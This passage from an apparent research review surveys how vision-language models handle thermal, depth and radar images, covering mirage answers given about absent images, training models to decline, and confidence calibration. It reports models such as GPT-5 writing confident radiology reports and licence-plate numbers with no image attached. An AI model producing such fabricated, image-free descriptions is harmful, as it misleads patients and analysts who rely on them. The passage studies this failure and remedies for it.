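GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both judges and among the models tested, so they may have rated explanations like their own more highly. But their combined verdicts agreed well with human labels on a small sample of 48 answers.

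Huang and colleagues also replaced the infrared images with synthetic photographs made by an image-editing model. Accuracy barely changed, but the explanations relied less on heat. This effect was strongest in the more capable models, probably because they describe what they see in a convincing photograph, including details that the editing model invented. The effect disappeared when the models could also see the infrared image.

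The researchers then built a system that criticises and rewrites an explanation while keeping the answer fixed. On a smaller set of questions, it raised the share of correct answers with a passing explanation from 87.5 to 93.9 per cent. The rewritten explanations may help a user check the answer against the image. But rewriting can make an explanation more convincing without giving the answer any better basis, so the higher share is not a reason to trust the model more.

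Asking a model for an explanation can also add mistakes. *MonoIR-RS* (2026) trained six models on infrared images taken from above and then tested them. The models made almost no unsupported claims in short captions, but when they had to explain the infrared evidence, they more often added thermal or physical details that the image did not support.

### Depth maps near mirrors

A depth map should help a model judge distance, and specialised training can help the model use it better. In *Beyond Omni*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model called UniSense on a million samples from eight kinds of sensor, including depth, thermal and radar. They kept the original language model frozen and added small components for each sensor. UniSense beat both general and specialised models on most of 12 tests. However, the closed models in its main depth comparison were the old GPT-4o and Claude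 3.5, so the results provide little evidence about whether a current general model would need such training.

Sometimes the depth map itself is wrong. When light from a depth sensor bounces off a mirror, reaches an object in the room and comes back the same way, the sensor records the length of that path, and the map shows open space behind a solid wall. *When Depth Lies* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIRA-Bench, a test built around this problem, with 1,011 images, each with a depth map, and 14,140 questions. The images show mirrors, windows, water and other reflective surfaces, indoors and outdoors, by day and by night.

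The researchers gave ten models the photograph and the depth map, with the reflective areas marked on both. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, answering 40.1 per cent of the questions correctly. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3 per cent, and guessing would score 14.1 per cent. People who answered a sample of the questions scored 85.0 per cent with the photograph alone and 90.7 per cent when they also had the depth map.

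Yin and colleagues tested one model, Qwen3.5-9B, with and without depth maps. Adding depth hardly changed overall accuracy, which went from 30.3 to 29.6 per cent. But on questions about whether moving in some direction risked a collision, accuracy fell from 52.6 to 36.0 per cent, close to the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. Marking the mirrors as well raised it only to 38.3 per cent. People did slightly better on the same kind of question with depth than without it, so the maps still contained useful information for someone who knew how mirrors affect them.

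The size of the drop is uncertain because the percentages fit a set of about 175 collision questions, which would make it 29 answers from one model. The options were "yes", "no" and "not sure", and the paper does not show how often the model chose each. If the depth map made Qwen3.5-9B answer "not sure" more often, part of the lost accuracy would come from caution, which is much less dangerous than wrongly calling a path clear. But depth raised the same model's accuracy on questions about whether it could reach an object, from 57.2 to 61.4 per cent.

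Yin and colleagues checked whether an extra picture simply confuses models. They gave four models 10,000 questions about scenes without reflections, and adding depth changed accuracy by less than one point. This suggests that mirrors contributed to the larger drop. But the questions were about the relative positions of objects, not collisions, so the check does not rule out that depth also hurts collision judgements in ordinary rooms. Depth did not help any of the four models. SpatialRGPT, which has dedicated depth processing, gained 1.79 points from it on a set of mirror questions but still got only 39.27 per cent right.

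Newer models have improved on some tasks but not others. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right next movement 39.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it scored 60.0 per cent on collision risk, slightly below the older model's 61.1 per cent.

### Ships and buildings in radar images

Radar provides the clearest example of models naming objects they cannot locate. *XLSAR-Bench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 405 synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, averaging 7,153 by 7,153 pixels. Earlier radar tests mostly used small cut-outs with a target in the middle. These images show whole scenes, which may contain hundreds of ships and are closer to what an analyst works with.

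GPT-6.1 Sol, one of OpenAI's recent models, answered 63.3 per cent of the test's multiple-choice questions correctly in English and 64.1 per cent in Chinese. GLM-5.3-flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 67.5 per cent in English and 70.2 per cent in Chinese. Human experts scored between 70 and 100 per cent, depending on the task.

GPT-6.1 Sol was good at identifying particular objects, getting 80.8 per cent right. It was much worse at counting objects across a whole scene, scoring 36.3 per cent compared with the experts' 70. Its lowest score, 25.9 per cent, was for naming the kinds of land use in a scene. That task is strict because a question can have several correct options, and the model has to choose all of them and no others.

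The models rarely located objects accurately. The researchers asked for a box around a described target, then divided the area where that box overlapped the correct one by the total area the two covered, so a perfect box scores 100 per cent. On the English descriptions, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 11.0 per cent, GLM-5.3-flash averaged 0.7 per cent, and no open general model averaged more than 0.24 per cent. Small misses can lower the score sharply when the target is small, since a box that misses a ship by one ship's length scores zero. Even so, only about a tenth of GPT-6.1 Sol's boxes reached an overlap of 50 per cent.

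Fine-tuning didn't help the model locate objects. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on other radar scenes, and its score on the English multiple-choice questions rose from 33.7 to 74.7 per cent, above both GPT-6.1 Sol and GLM-5.3-flash. But its average box overlap stayed at about 0.1 per cent. A user who saw only the multiple-choice score might expect the model to locate the ships it was counting.

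Some of these errors may come from the size of the images rather than from radar. The fine-tuned model received a shrunken version of each scene, and shrinking a 7,000-pixel scene to 1,000 pixels would reduce a ship 21 pixels long to three pixels. Jiang and colleagues did not ask the same questions about optical images of the same size, so their results can't separate the effect of image size from that of radar. The reference answers are also imperfect. A second reviewer checked 700 of them and agreed with the first 83.1 per cent of the time, and senior reviewers settled the unresolved cases.

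The models also described whole scenes. For one image with 467 ships spread over nine stretches of coast, GLM-5.3-flash left out how the ships were distributed. For another, it described airport facilities without evidence in the image. An analyst could probably work around the omission, but might act on the unsupported description by sending someone to find the facilities.

Comparing LLaVA-1.5 with GeoChat helps to separate the effect of viewpoint from that of the sensor. Both use the same language model, but GeoChat's developers trained it on ordinary satellite images. On the English radar questions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 25.0 per cent and GeoChat 26.1 per cent, so training on overhead views seems to have barely helped with radar. SARChat, a smaller model trained on radar images, scored 60.8 per cent, close to GPT-6.1 Sol.

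That last score may be too high. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0*, point out that radar researchers have few public datasets, so the same images often end up in both the training and the test sets. Jiang and colleagues drew their scenes from 11 public datasets and kept those for their own fine-tuning separate from their test scenes, but they couldn't control which images SARChat's developers had used earlier.

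Chen and colleagues rated 40 vision-language models and 75 vision-only models for radar work, using published evidence alone. They found no significant advantage for vision-language models built specifically for radar over those trained on a mix of satellite data that included some radar. They attribute this largely to a shortage of good public radar data. Their performance rating combines accuracy with how many tasks a paper covers, how good its comparisons are and whether others could repeat its experiments. A radar model could therefore be more accurate than its rivals and still get a middling score because its developers kept the code private.

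Chen and colleagues divide the understanding of radar into separate abilities. A model may have learned facts about synthetic aperture radar (SAR) from text and still not recognise a SAR image. Another may recognise the image but interpret a radar shadow as one cast by the sun. They also show how much results depend on the choice of test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote much better captions than LLaVA-1.5-7B in one radar test, but LLaVA-1.5-7B scored better on several measures in another.

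There is little evidence on the newest models. *ThermEval*, IF-Bench, MIRA-Bench and XLSAR-Bench did not include any model from the Claude 5 or Gemini 4 families, and GPT-6.1 Sol was tested only on radar. Gemini improved so much at reading temperatures between versions 2.5 and 3 that scores from even a year ago are a poor guide to what current models can do with thermal images. There is less reason to assume that models have improved as much at locating objects in large radar scenes, since even GPT-6.1 Sol did so badly.

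### Why perception matters to safety

When the danger is visible only in the picture, a model has to recognise it before it can refuse. Suppose a contractor uploads a thermal image of a derelict building and asks for a demolition plan. If the model overlooks two people sleeping inside, it won't recognise the request as dangerous, and more refusal training would not fix that. The undercounting in *ThermEval* suggests that overlooking people is a realistic mistake. Refusal training would not help with a knife that a model fails to recognise in a baggage X-ray either.

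Mistakes in the other direction can cause over-refusal. A model that misidentifies warm machinery as people might refuse to help with a safe demolition job. In a refusal test this would look like excessive caution, although refusing would have been right if people had been there. Anyone who tests refusal on thermal or radar images therefore needs to check what the model identifies in the picture as well as whether it refuses.

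A model also has to recognise what an image shows before it can judge whether a reading is plausible. A mirror can make a depth map show a room that isn't there, even when the map looks sharp. To catch the error, the model has to identify the mirror and account for its effect on the reading. Similarly, InternVL3-8B sometimes misread 33.5 °C as 335 °C on a printed temperature scale. A model should reject 335 °C as the temperature of a human forehead, but it can do so only if it has recognised the forehead.

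Yin and colleagues give some evidence that perception errors carry through to decisions. They matched questions about reaching or approaching an object with simpler questions about where the object was and whether it was a reflection. GPT-5.4 got 63.9 per cent of the decisions wrong when it had made at least one mistake on the simpler questions, and 45.3 per cent when it had made none. For Qwen3.5-9B the figures were 65.9 and 56.5 per cent. Difficult scenes could cause both kinds of error, so the link may not be entirely causal. Seeing correctly is also not enough, since both models still got around half of the decisions wrong after answering the simpler questions correctly.

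A model with poor perception could still be fairly safe if its stated confidence fell whenever it was likely to be wrong, because a robot could then stop and a person could check the image. Yin and colleagues asked every model to state its confidence with each answer, so they could have tested directly whether this happens near mirrors, but they report only accuracy.

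## Answers that do not come from the image

A VLM can answer a question about an image without using the image. Suppose a patient tries to upload a chest X-ray and the upload fails. The language model receives only the patient's words: "Please interpret this chest X-ray. Are there any abnormal findings?" In its training data, questions like this came with an image and a definite answer, so the most likely continuation is a radiology report. GPT-5 wrote such a report when given this prompt without an image. It described clear lungs and a normal-sized heart, and concluded that there was no acute abnormality.

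GPT-5's report is a mirage, an answer given as if read from an image that is absent, blank or unrelated to the question. Mirages differ from ordinary hallucinations, in which a model receives an image but adds false details when describing it. A mirage can be correct. Many chest X-rays are normal, so the report might match the patient's real X-ray, but it would not be evidence of what that X-ray showed.

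### Describing images that are not there

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Mirage*, 2026) obtained the GPT-5 report by sending models 200 questions about images with no image attached. The questions covered 20 subjects, including X-rays, number plates and satellite views. A reply counted as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60 per cent of the time on average.

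Many of the replies were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate, said a crowd had exactly 98 people and described Lake Nicaragua in a satellite view. When the researchers asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle.

Prompt wording made a large difference. An instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models. The companies' chat websites detected missing images more often than their programming interfaces did, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question seemed to remove that advantage. This matters for automatic systems, because software that checks a thermal camera every minute probably sends the same prompt each time, and the prompt will still mention an image when the camera has failed.

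Invented medical findings tended to be alarming. Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached, although none was, and asked it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times each for chest X-rays, brain scans, heart traces, tissue slides and pictures of moles. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but diseases were more common overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt may explain part of this, because asking for a diagnosis suggests that something is wrong. A reassuring mirage like GPT-5's could be more dangerous than an alarming one, because nobody would order further tests.

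### Test scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues also gave four models six standard tests with the images or video frames removed. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their normal scores. Three of the tests were medical: VQA-RAD on radiology, MicroVQA on microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM on clinical cases. The table gives accuracy for two of these, the ones for which the paper reports how many questions three of the models got right without images.

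| Test and model | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% |

On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1 per cent without images and gained 36.7 points with them. This contradicts the paper's statement that, for every model and test, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro also gained far more from the images than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so newer models may rely on them more.

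Some of the accuracy without images is luck, since random guessing among five options is right 20 per cent of the time. The researchers tried to correct for this by removing every question that any of the three models got right without the image. On the remaining 240 MicroVQA questions, accuracy with images was only 15 to 23 per cent. But this method also removes questions that a model guessed correctly by chance, and it leaves those where the obvious guess is wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) applied the same rule to five models and flagged 61 per cent of its multiple-choice questions. The rule would have flagged about 70 per cent if all five models had guessed at random.

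Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test on chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. The comparison favours the small model, which was trained on questions from the same source. The result shows that the wording and answer options in ReXVQA give away many of the answers, but not that the larger models ignore X-rays.

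Better questions can stop mirages from raising a model's score, but they don't stop the model from producing them. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested open models on ordinary pictures, and accuracy on its basic questions fell by 34 to 61 points when the researchers removed the images. On the CT and MR questions in *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), accuracy without images fell to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but the models rarely mentioned that the image was missing and instead guessed common body parts or diseases.

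### Why training allows it

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirage to the way developers train VLMs. Each training example has an image V, a question Q and a correct answer A, and the model receives a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher average penalty than the best model that uses it. The difference is exactly

I(A;V|Q) = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V)

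H(A|Q) is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and H(A|Q,V) is the uncertainty given both the question and the image. Their difference, I(A;V|Q), is the information the image adds about the answer.

Suppose a training set asks "Is there fluid around the lungs?" about 1,000 X-rays. The answer is "no" for 900 and "yes" for 100, and the image always settles it. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, the penalty in bits is −log₂ p. A model that reads every X-ray perfectly gives the correct answer a probability of 1 and has no penalty. A model that ignores the X-rays does best by always giving "no" 90 per cent and "yes" 10 per cent. Its penalty is 0.152 bits when the answer is "no" and 3.322 bits when it is "yes", which averages

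0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits

I(A;V|Q) is the amount of information the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. For a yes/no question whose answer is fully determined by the image, it is 1 bit if half the answers are "yes" and 0.081 bits if only one in a hundred is. A model therefore loses less by ignoring the image when the answer is easy to guess from the question.

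With enough training, however, even a small penalty should lead a model to use the image. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the language model hinders this because it starts out well trained and can learn to answer from the text before the vision side has improved much. This part of the theory explains why a model might make little use of images, but not why a model that reads X-rays well would describe one that isn't there.

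The training data contain no missing, blank or mismatched images, so training never penalises a bad reply to one. Ahmed and colleagues propose that in these cases the model answers as if it had the most likely image for the question. People tend to collect medical images that show something noteworthy, which would explain why the findings that models invent are so often alarming.

Their experiments favour this second explanation. In one, they further trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions paired with the correct images. Its accuracy rose from 49.0 to 56.2 per cent, but the share of blank or wrong images that produced a mirage rose from 44.7 to 96.4 per cent. The training had almost erased the model's initial, limited ability to detect such images. In another, they trained the model only to match each question with its own image, which should make it attend more to images. The mirage rate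 still rose, from 45.0 to 72.6 per cent, because the training included no examples of declining to answer.

The researchers also measured how much images helped five larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Images raised average accuracy from 12 to 89 per cent on scanned documents, but only from 61 to 74 per cent on ReXVQA and from 41 to 43 per cent on MedXpertQA-MM. These gains also depend on how well a model can use the image, so they don't measure I(A;V|Q) directly. For example, most replies had a limit of 128 tokens, whereas with much longer reasoning, the models in Asadi and colleagues' study gained 17 to 40 points from the images on MedXpertQA-MM.

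### Training models to decline

As a remedy, Ahmed and colleagues propose training on bad images as well as good ones. Their method, TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence), has two stages. The first adjusts the projector so that a question matches its own image better than four alternatives. The second trains small additions to the language model on 3,000 questions, each in four versions. One version has the right image and the normal answer. The other three replace the image with a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray) or a wrong one of a different kind (such as a scanned invoice). For these, the correct reply is to decline and say what is wrong with the image.

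The researchers applied TIDE to ten open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, training some of them more than once, and tested them on 1,000 new questions. GPT-5.5 judged the replies using descriptions of the images. The models gave mirages for 45.0 to 88.2 per cent of the blank and wrong images before training, and for 2.9 to 18.1 per cent afterwards.

The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, show which images remained difficult.

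| Image shown | Failure | Original model | After TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different kind | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | False abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |

A blank image is easy to recognise without reading the question, but another patient's X-ray looks much like the right one, and about a quarter of these images still produced a mirage. In a hospital, this mistake matters most because a mixed-up file is harder for staff to notice than an empty one.

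The rate of false abstention under TIDE is also hard to predict. It ranged from 3.5 to 25.0 per cent across the four runs, which differed only in their random starting point, and was highest in the runs with the fewest mirages. The lowest mirage rate, 2.9 per cent, came from a run of InternVL3-8B that declined 44.3 per cent of questions with the right image. Part of this depends on where the threshold for declining is set. In a smaller test of one Qwen run, making the model less likely to decline cut false abstention from 29.2 to 10.0 per cent, while mirages rose from about 6 to 10.3 per cent.

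The judge was too strict, so the mirage rates are probably too high, but training did reduce mirages. People who labelled a sample of replies from one run put the mirage rate at 39.4 per cent before training and 11.8 per cent after. The improvement depended on including wrong images in the training. When the researchers taught the model to decline unanswerable questions but always showed it the right image, the mirage rate stayed at 77.3 per cent.

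Another option is to leave the model unchanged and add a detector that blocks suspicious answers. *Mirage Probes* (2026) argues that a reply alone does not show whether the model relied on the image, so it compares replies with and without the image and looks for signs of mirage in the model's internal activity. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) instead checks how well the image fits the question before accepting the answer. In Ahmed and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best detectors prevented about as many mirages as TIDE but blocked more correct answers.

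### Unsupported answers about satellite images

Satellite images add a different problem, because the right image may be present but hard to read. According to *Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model may fail to find the small part of a large scene that matters, or may find it but not see it clearly enough. In either case, it may give the answer that the question makes likely.

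The RSHBench test has 371 questions about images taken from above. Three other AI models checked each answer and the reasoning behind it for claims that the image did not support. They found such claims in 47.4 per cent of GPT-4o's replies, 49.1 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 61.2 per cent of those from Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. A much weaker model, LLaVA-1.5, had almost the same rate as GPT-4o. Perhaps LLaVA-1.5 made fewer claims in total, which would make the rate a poor guide to which model is more useful.

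Liu and colleagues then tested a method called RADAR, which is unrelated to radar images. It compares the model's attention when answering the user's question with its attention when asked to describe the scene in general, then zooms in on the areas that get more attention for the question. If the attention is too spread out, it doesn't crop the image. RADAR reduced the share of replies with unsupported claims from 49.9 to 38.8 per cent for GeoZero, a specialised satellite model. Some of the false claims therefore arose because the relevant detail was in the image but too small for the model to use.

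Models can also be wrong about the image as a whole. In *RSHallu*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a model that called a greyscale satellite image a colour one and then reported ten buildings where there was farmland. They wrote or collected 2,023 questions, some of them misleading, such as asking where a ship is when there isn't one. Experts checked 300 answers from each of seven models, and the share free of hallucination ranged from 36.3 per cent for LHRS-Bot, a model for satellite images, to 69.0 per cent for mPLUG-Owl3, a general-purpose model.

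But on questions about the type or resolution of the image, only 16.7 per cent of mPLUG-Owl3's answers were free of hallucination, compared with 91.3 per cent for the satellite model VHM. The experts saw few questions of this kind, but an automatic check of all of them found a similar gap, with 27.8 per cent for mPLUG-Owl3 and 89.6 per cent for VHM. General ability evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can identify what sort of image it has been given. The test included only colour and greyscale images, so it doesn't show how models would perform on radar or infrared.

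Zhou and colleagues tested three models, and all did better when warned that a question might mention things not in the image. The warning and a request to describe the scene first together raised LLaVA-1.5's share of hallucination-free answers from 50.1 to 60.9 per cent. (The paper's summary gives this gain as 21.63 percentage points, but that is the relative increase.) Further training on 30,000 questions, half of them misleading, raised Qwen2-VL's share from 70.4 to 77.3 per cent.

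Liu, Zhang and colleagues, whose group also produced RSHBench, went on to try to train models to correct themselves (*Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*, 2026). They trained a small detector to find unsupported statements and explain what was wrong with them. Their system, FaithRS, uses this feedback to train a second model to revise its reasoning, and leaves the final answer alone if it was already correct. Average accuracy on four satellite tests rose by 11.64 points for a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters, by 5.90 for one with 4 billion and by 3.29 for one with 9 billion. The largest model's score fell on one of the tests, from 62.09 to 57.51 per cent.

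Most of the smallest model's gain came from ordinary training on worked examples, which added 9.10 points before the model learned to use the detector's feedback. Higher accuracy also doesn't prove that the answers rest on the image. *A Benchmark for Ultra-High-Resolution Remote Sensing MLLMs* (2025) reports that the text-only Qwen3-8B scored 51.6 per cent on the reasoning part of XLRS-Bench without the satellite images, while GPT-4o scored 45.2 per cent with them. FaithRS's main results don't include scores with the images removed, or replies to blank or wrong images.

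### Whether unusual sensors make mirages more likely

None of these studies compared mirage rates for photographs with rates for thermal, depth or radar images, so the effect of an unusual sensor has to be inferred.

The main reason to expect more mirages with these images is that the vision encoder extracts less usable information from them. In *T-CLIP*, CLIP ranked the right caption for a thermal image first only 0.3 per cent of the time. If the encoder passes on little that the language model can use, the words of the question should have more influence on the answer. The fixed answers of 37 °C in *ThermEval* look like an example. Such images are also rare in training, so mistakes on them barely affect the average penalty. Ahmed and colleagues' argument about missing images therefore applies to them in a weaker form.

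The closest direct evidence concerns depth maps. Objects higher up in a photograph are often farther away, and *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026) tested what happens when this cue conflicts with the depth sensor's measurements. Adding the photograph to the depth map did little harm when the two agreed, but accuracy fell by 33.5 points when they conflicted. The model seems to have relied on the familiar cue over the measurement. The misleading cue came from a real photograph of the scene, so this isn't a mirage, but it does suggest that models can neglect a sensor reading when a more familiar cue points to an answer.

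There are also reasons to expect fewer mirages. Language models are trained on much less text about radar images than about photographs, so they may have no obvious default answer. An image that looks out of place can also make a model more cautious. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave mirages for 37.5 per cent of wrong images of the same kind but only 23.7 per cent of those of a different kind. A grainy radar image might have the same effect. A thermal image of a street probably wouldn't, because it still looks like a street and the usual questions about streets seem to apply.

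Mirages seem more likely with thermal images than with photographs, particularly when someone asks about a detail the sensor can't record, such as paint colour. The case that radar images also make mirages more likely is weaker. Existing remedies may not carry over well to these kinds of image. TIDE worked on kinds of image left out of its training, with an average mirage rate of 9.0 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent when it trained on all ten kinds. However, none of the ten was thermal, depth or radar. Detectors that use CLIP to judge whether an image fits a question could reject genuine thermal images, because CLIP matches them so poorly.

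Datasets that pair a photograph with a thermal image of the same scene would allow a direct test. A researcher could ask the same question about both images, then replace each with one of a different scene from the same sensor and ask again. If the answers changed less often after the thermal swap, even on questions answerable from either image, the model would be relying less on the thermal image than on the photograph.

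## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

People can use a model's confidence to spot doubtful answers only if it is lower when the model is likely to be wrong. Nearly all the evidence on whether this happens in VLMs comes from medical images and ordinary photographs.

### Measuring calibration

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

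ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about X-rays. It gives 80 answers a confidence of 0.90, and 60 per cent of those are right. It gives the other 20 a confidence of 0.60, and 55 per cent of those are right. The ECE is

(0.8 × 0.30) + (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.25

A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0, but a low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. The model in the example got 59 answers right. If it had given every answer a confidence of 0.59, its ECE would have been 0, but the confidence scores wouldn't have helped anyone decide which answers to check.

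Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model in the example scores only 0.52.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in several ways. Internal confidence is the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. Stated confidence is a number that the model writes when asked, such as "90 per cent", and is generated like the rest of the reply. A third method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Users of commercial models often have to rely on stated confidence because many companies don't reveal the internal probabilities.

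Internal and stated confidence can differ greatly. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, on clear photographs. The model's internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 and its stated confidence only 0.49, although the two looked the same on a standard plot of confidence against accuracy. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) also favours internal confidence. On questions about which objects were in a photograph, stated confidence typically had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.65 and clustered around multiples of ten.

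A model's internal confidence can also exceed its accuracy. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average internal confidence of 0.999 on 2,000 questions about photographs, but only 55.6 per cent of its answers were right. The paper suggests that very short answers may have inflated the confidence score. A rule that accepted only answers with a confidence above 0.9 would still have accepted every mistake.

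### Overconfidence on medical scans

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) provides the broadest evidence on non-photographic images. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues tested eight general-purpose open models on three sets of questions about radiology images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans. They asked each question 20 times and measured confidence by how much the answers agreed.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
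|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 0.307 |
| InternVL3-2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 0.227 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 0.204 |
| InternVL3-38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 0.231 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 0.213 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 0.285 |

Every model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Larger models were not reliably better calibrated. Qwen3-VL-32B was about nine points more accurate than the 2-billion-parameter version, but also about nine points more confident. The gap between confidence and accuracy was wider when the models wrote their own answers than when they answered yes or no.

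Asking the models to reason step by step barely improved the match between their stated confidence and their accuracy. Most ways of asking for a stated confidence were no better than the simplest one, but asking for several possible answers with a probability for each gave a modest improvement.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, got a larger improvement by warning each model that it would be punished for confident mistakes, then challenging its answer or asking it to explain. A separate language model read the exchange, without seeing the scan, and set a new confidence. This reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.277 to 0.198 for Molmo-7B, a general-purpose model, and from 0.443 to 0.262 for LLaVA-Med, which has extra medical training and was the worst calibrated of the four models.

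Much of the gain may come from the second model, so this result is consistent with Byun and colleagues' finding about prompts. The warning alone reduced LLaVA-Med's ECE only to 0.425 and raised Molmo's to 0.309. Even after the full interrogation, AUROC was 0.55 to 0.59, so a doctor still couldn't rely on the stated confidence to find the wrong answers.

Neither study included similar questions about photographs, so the results don't show that scans make overconfidence worse. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's calibration error on photographs, an ECE of 0.443, was larger than any in the table, although it was measured using a different kind of confidence. The models may be overconfident on any hard question, whatever the type of image.

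### Rescaling the confidence

A developer can leave the model alone and correct its confidence afterwards. The correction is a formula fitted to a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Temperature scaling works on the raw scores z that a model calculates for the possible answers before turning them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

The temperature, T, is a single number. A value above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which answer the model chooses. With two possible answers and T = 2, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91.

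Platt scaling needs only the confidence s, so it also works on stated confidence:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

The developer chooses a and b so that p matches the observed accuracy as closely as possible.

Byun and colleagues found that Platt scaling reduced calibration error much more than prompting did. Averaged over the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on yes-or-no questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open questions. The best prompt lowered ECE on open questions only to 0.356. After Platt scaling, a variant of ECE that puts the same number of answers in each group was still about 0.10, so more error may remain than the main figures show.

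Platt scaling normally keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC stays the same. For Qwen3-VL-8B's stated confidence on yes-or-no questions, AUROC was 0.600 both before and after scaling. Scaling can lower a stated confidence of 95 per cent to 65 per cent when only 65 per cent of the answers are correct, but it can't identify which answers are wrong.

To improve discrimination, Byun and colleagues also altered the image and checked how much the model's answers changed. A confident answer that barely depends on the image is suspect for the same reasons as a mirage. Combining this check with the model's confidence raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points across the eight models and by 7.3 points on open questions. The check should in principle work on thermal images, since it needs no knowledge of the sensor, but they tested it only on radiology images.

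### Results by type of medical image

In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) compared calibration across three types of medical image in 1,638 experimental runs. They tested CLIP-type classifiers, which compare an image with a written description of each possible diagnosis and choose the best match. These models give a probability for each option but don't write answers, so the results may not apply to chatbots.

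Of the three image types, only the chest X-rays are non-photographic; the others are colour photographs of the retina and microscope images of tissue. The researchers adapted each classifier with 16 labelled examples per category, then tested it on images from the same collection or from a different one. The table gives average results without an extra calibration method.

| Images and models | Accuracy, same collection | ECE, same collection | Accuracy, different collection | ECE, different collection |
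|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina photographs, eight models | 66.9% | 0.045 | 47.3% | 0.186 |
| Tissue slides, two models | 86.1% | 0.066 | 49.6% | 0.234 |
| Chest X-rays, BioMedCLIP | 73.6% | 0.078 | 74.6% | 0.090 |
| Chest X-rays, MedCLIP | 65.8% | 0.240 | 79.2% | 0.290 |

Calibration got much worse on retina photographs and tissue slides from a new source. It changed less on X-rays, but that result comes from only two models and one new collection. On that collection, BioMedCLIP's expected calibration error was 0.070 when its examples came from the same source and 0.090 when they didn't, while MedCLIP's was 0.29 either way.

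These changes of source involve different hospitals, cameras, patients and rates of disease, so they are smaller than a change of sensor. A new source of retina photographs can quadruple the calibration error, so a switch from photographs to thermal images could plausibly increase it at least as much. This is untested, because no model in the study was adapted on one type of image and tested on another.

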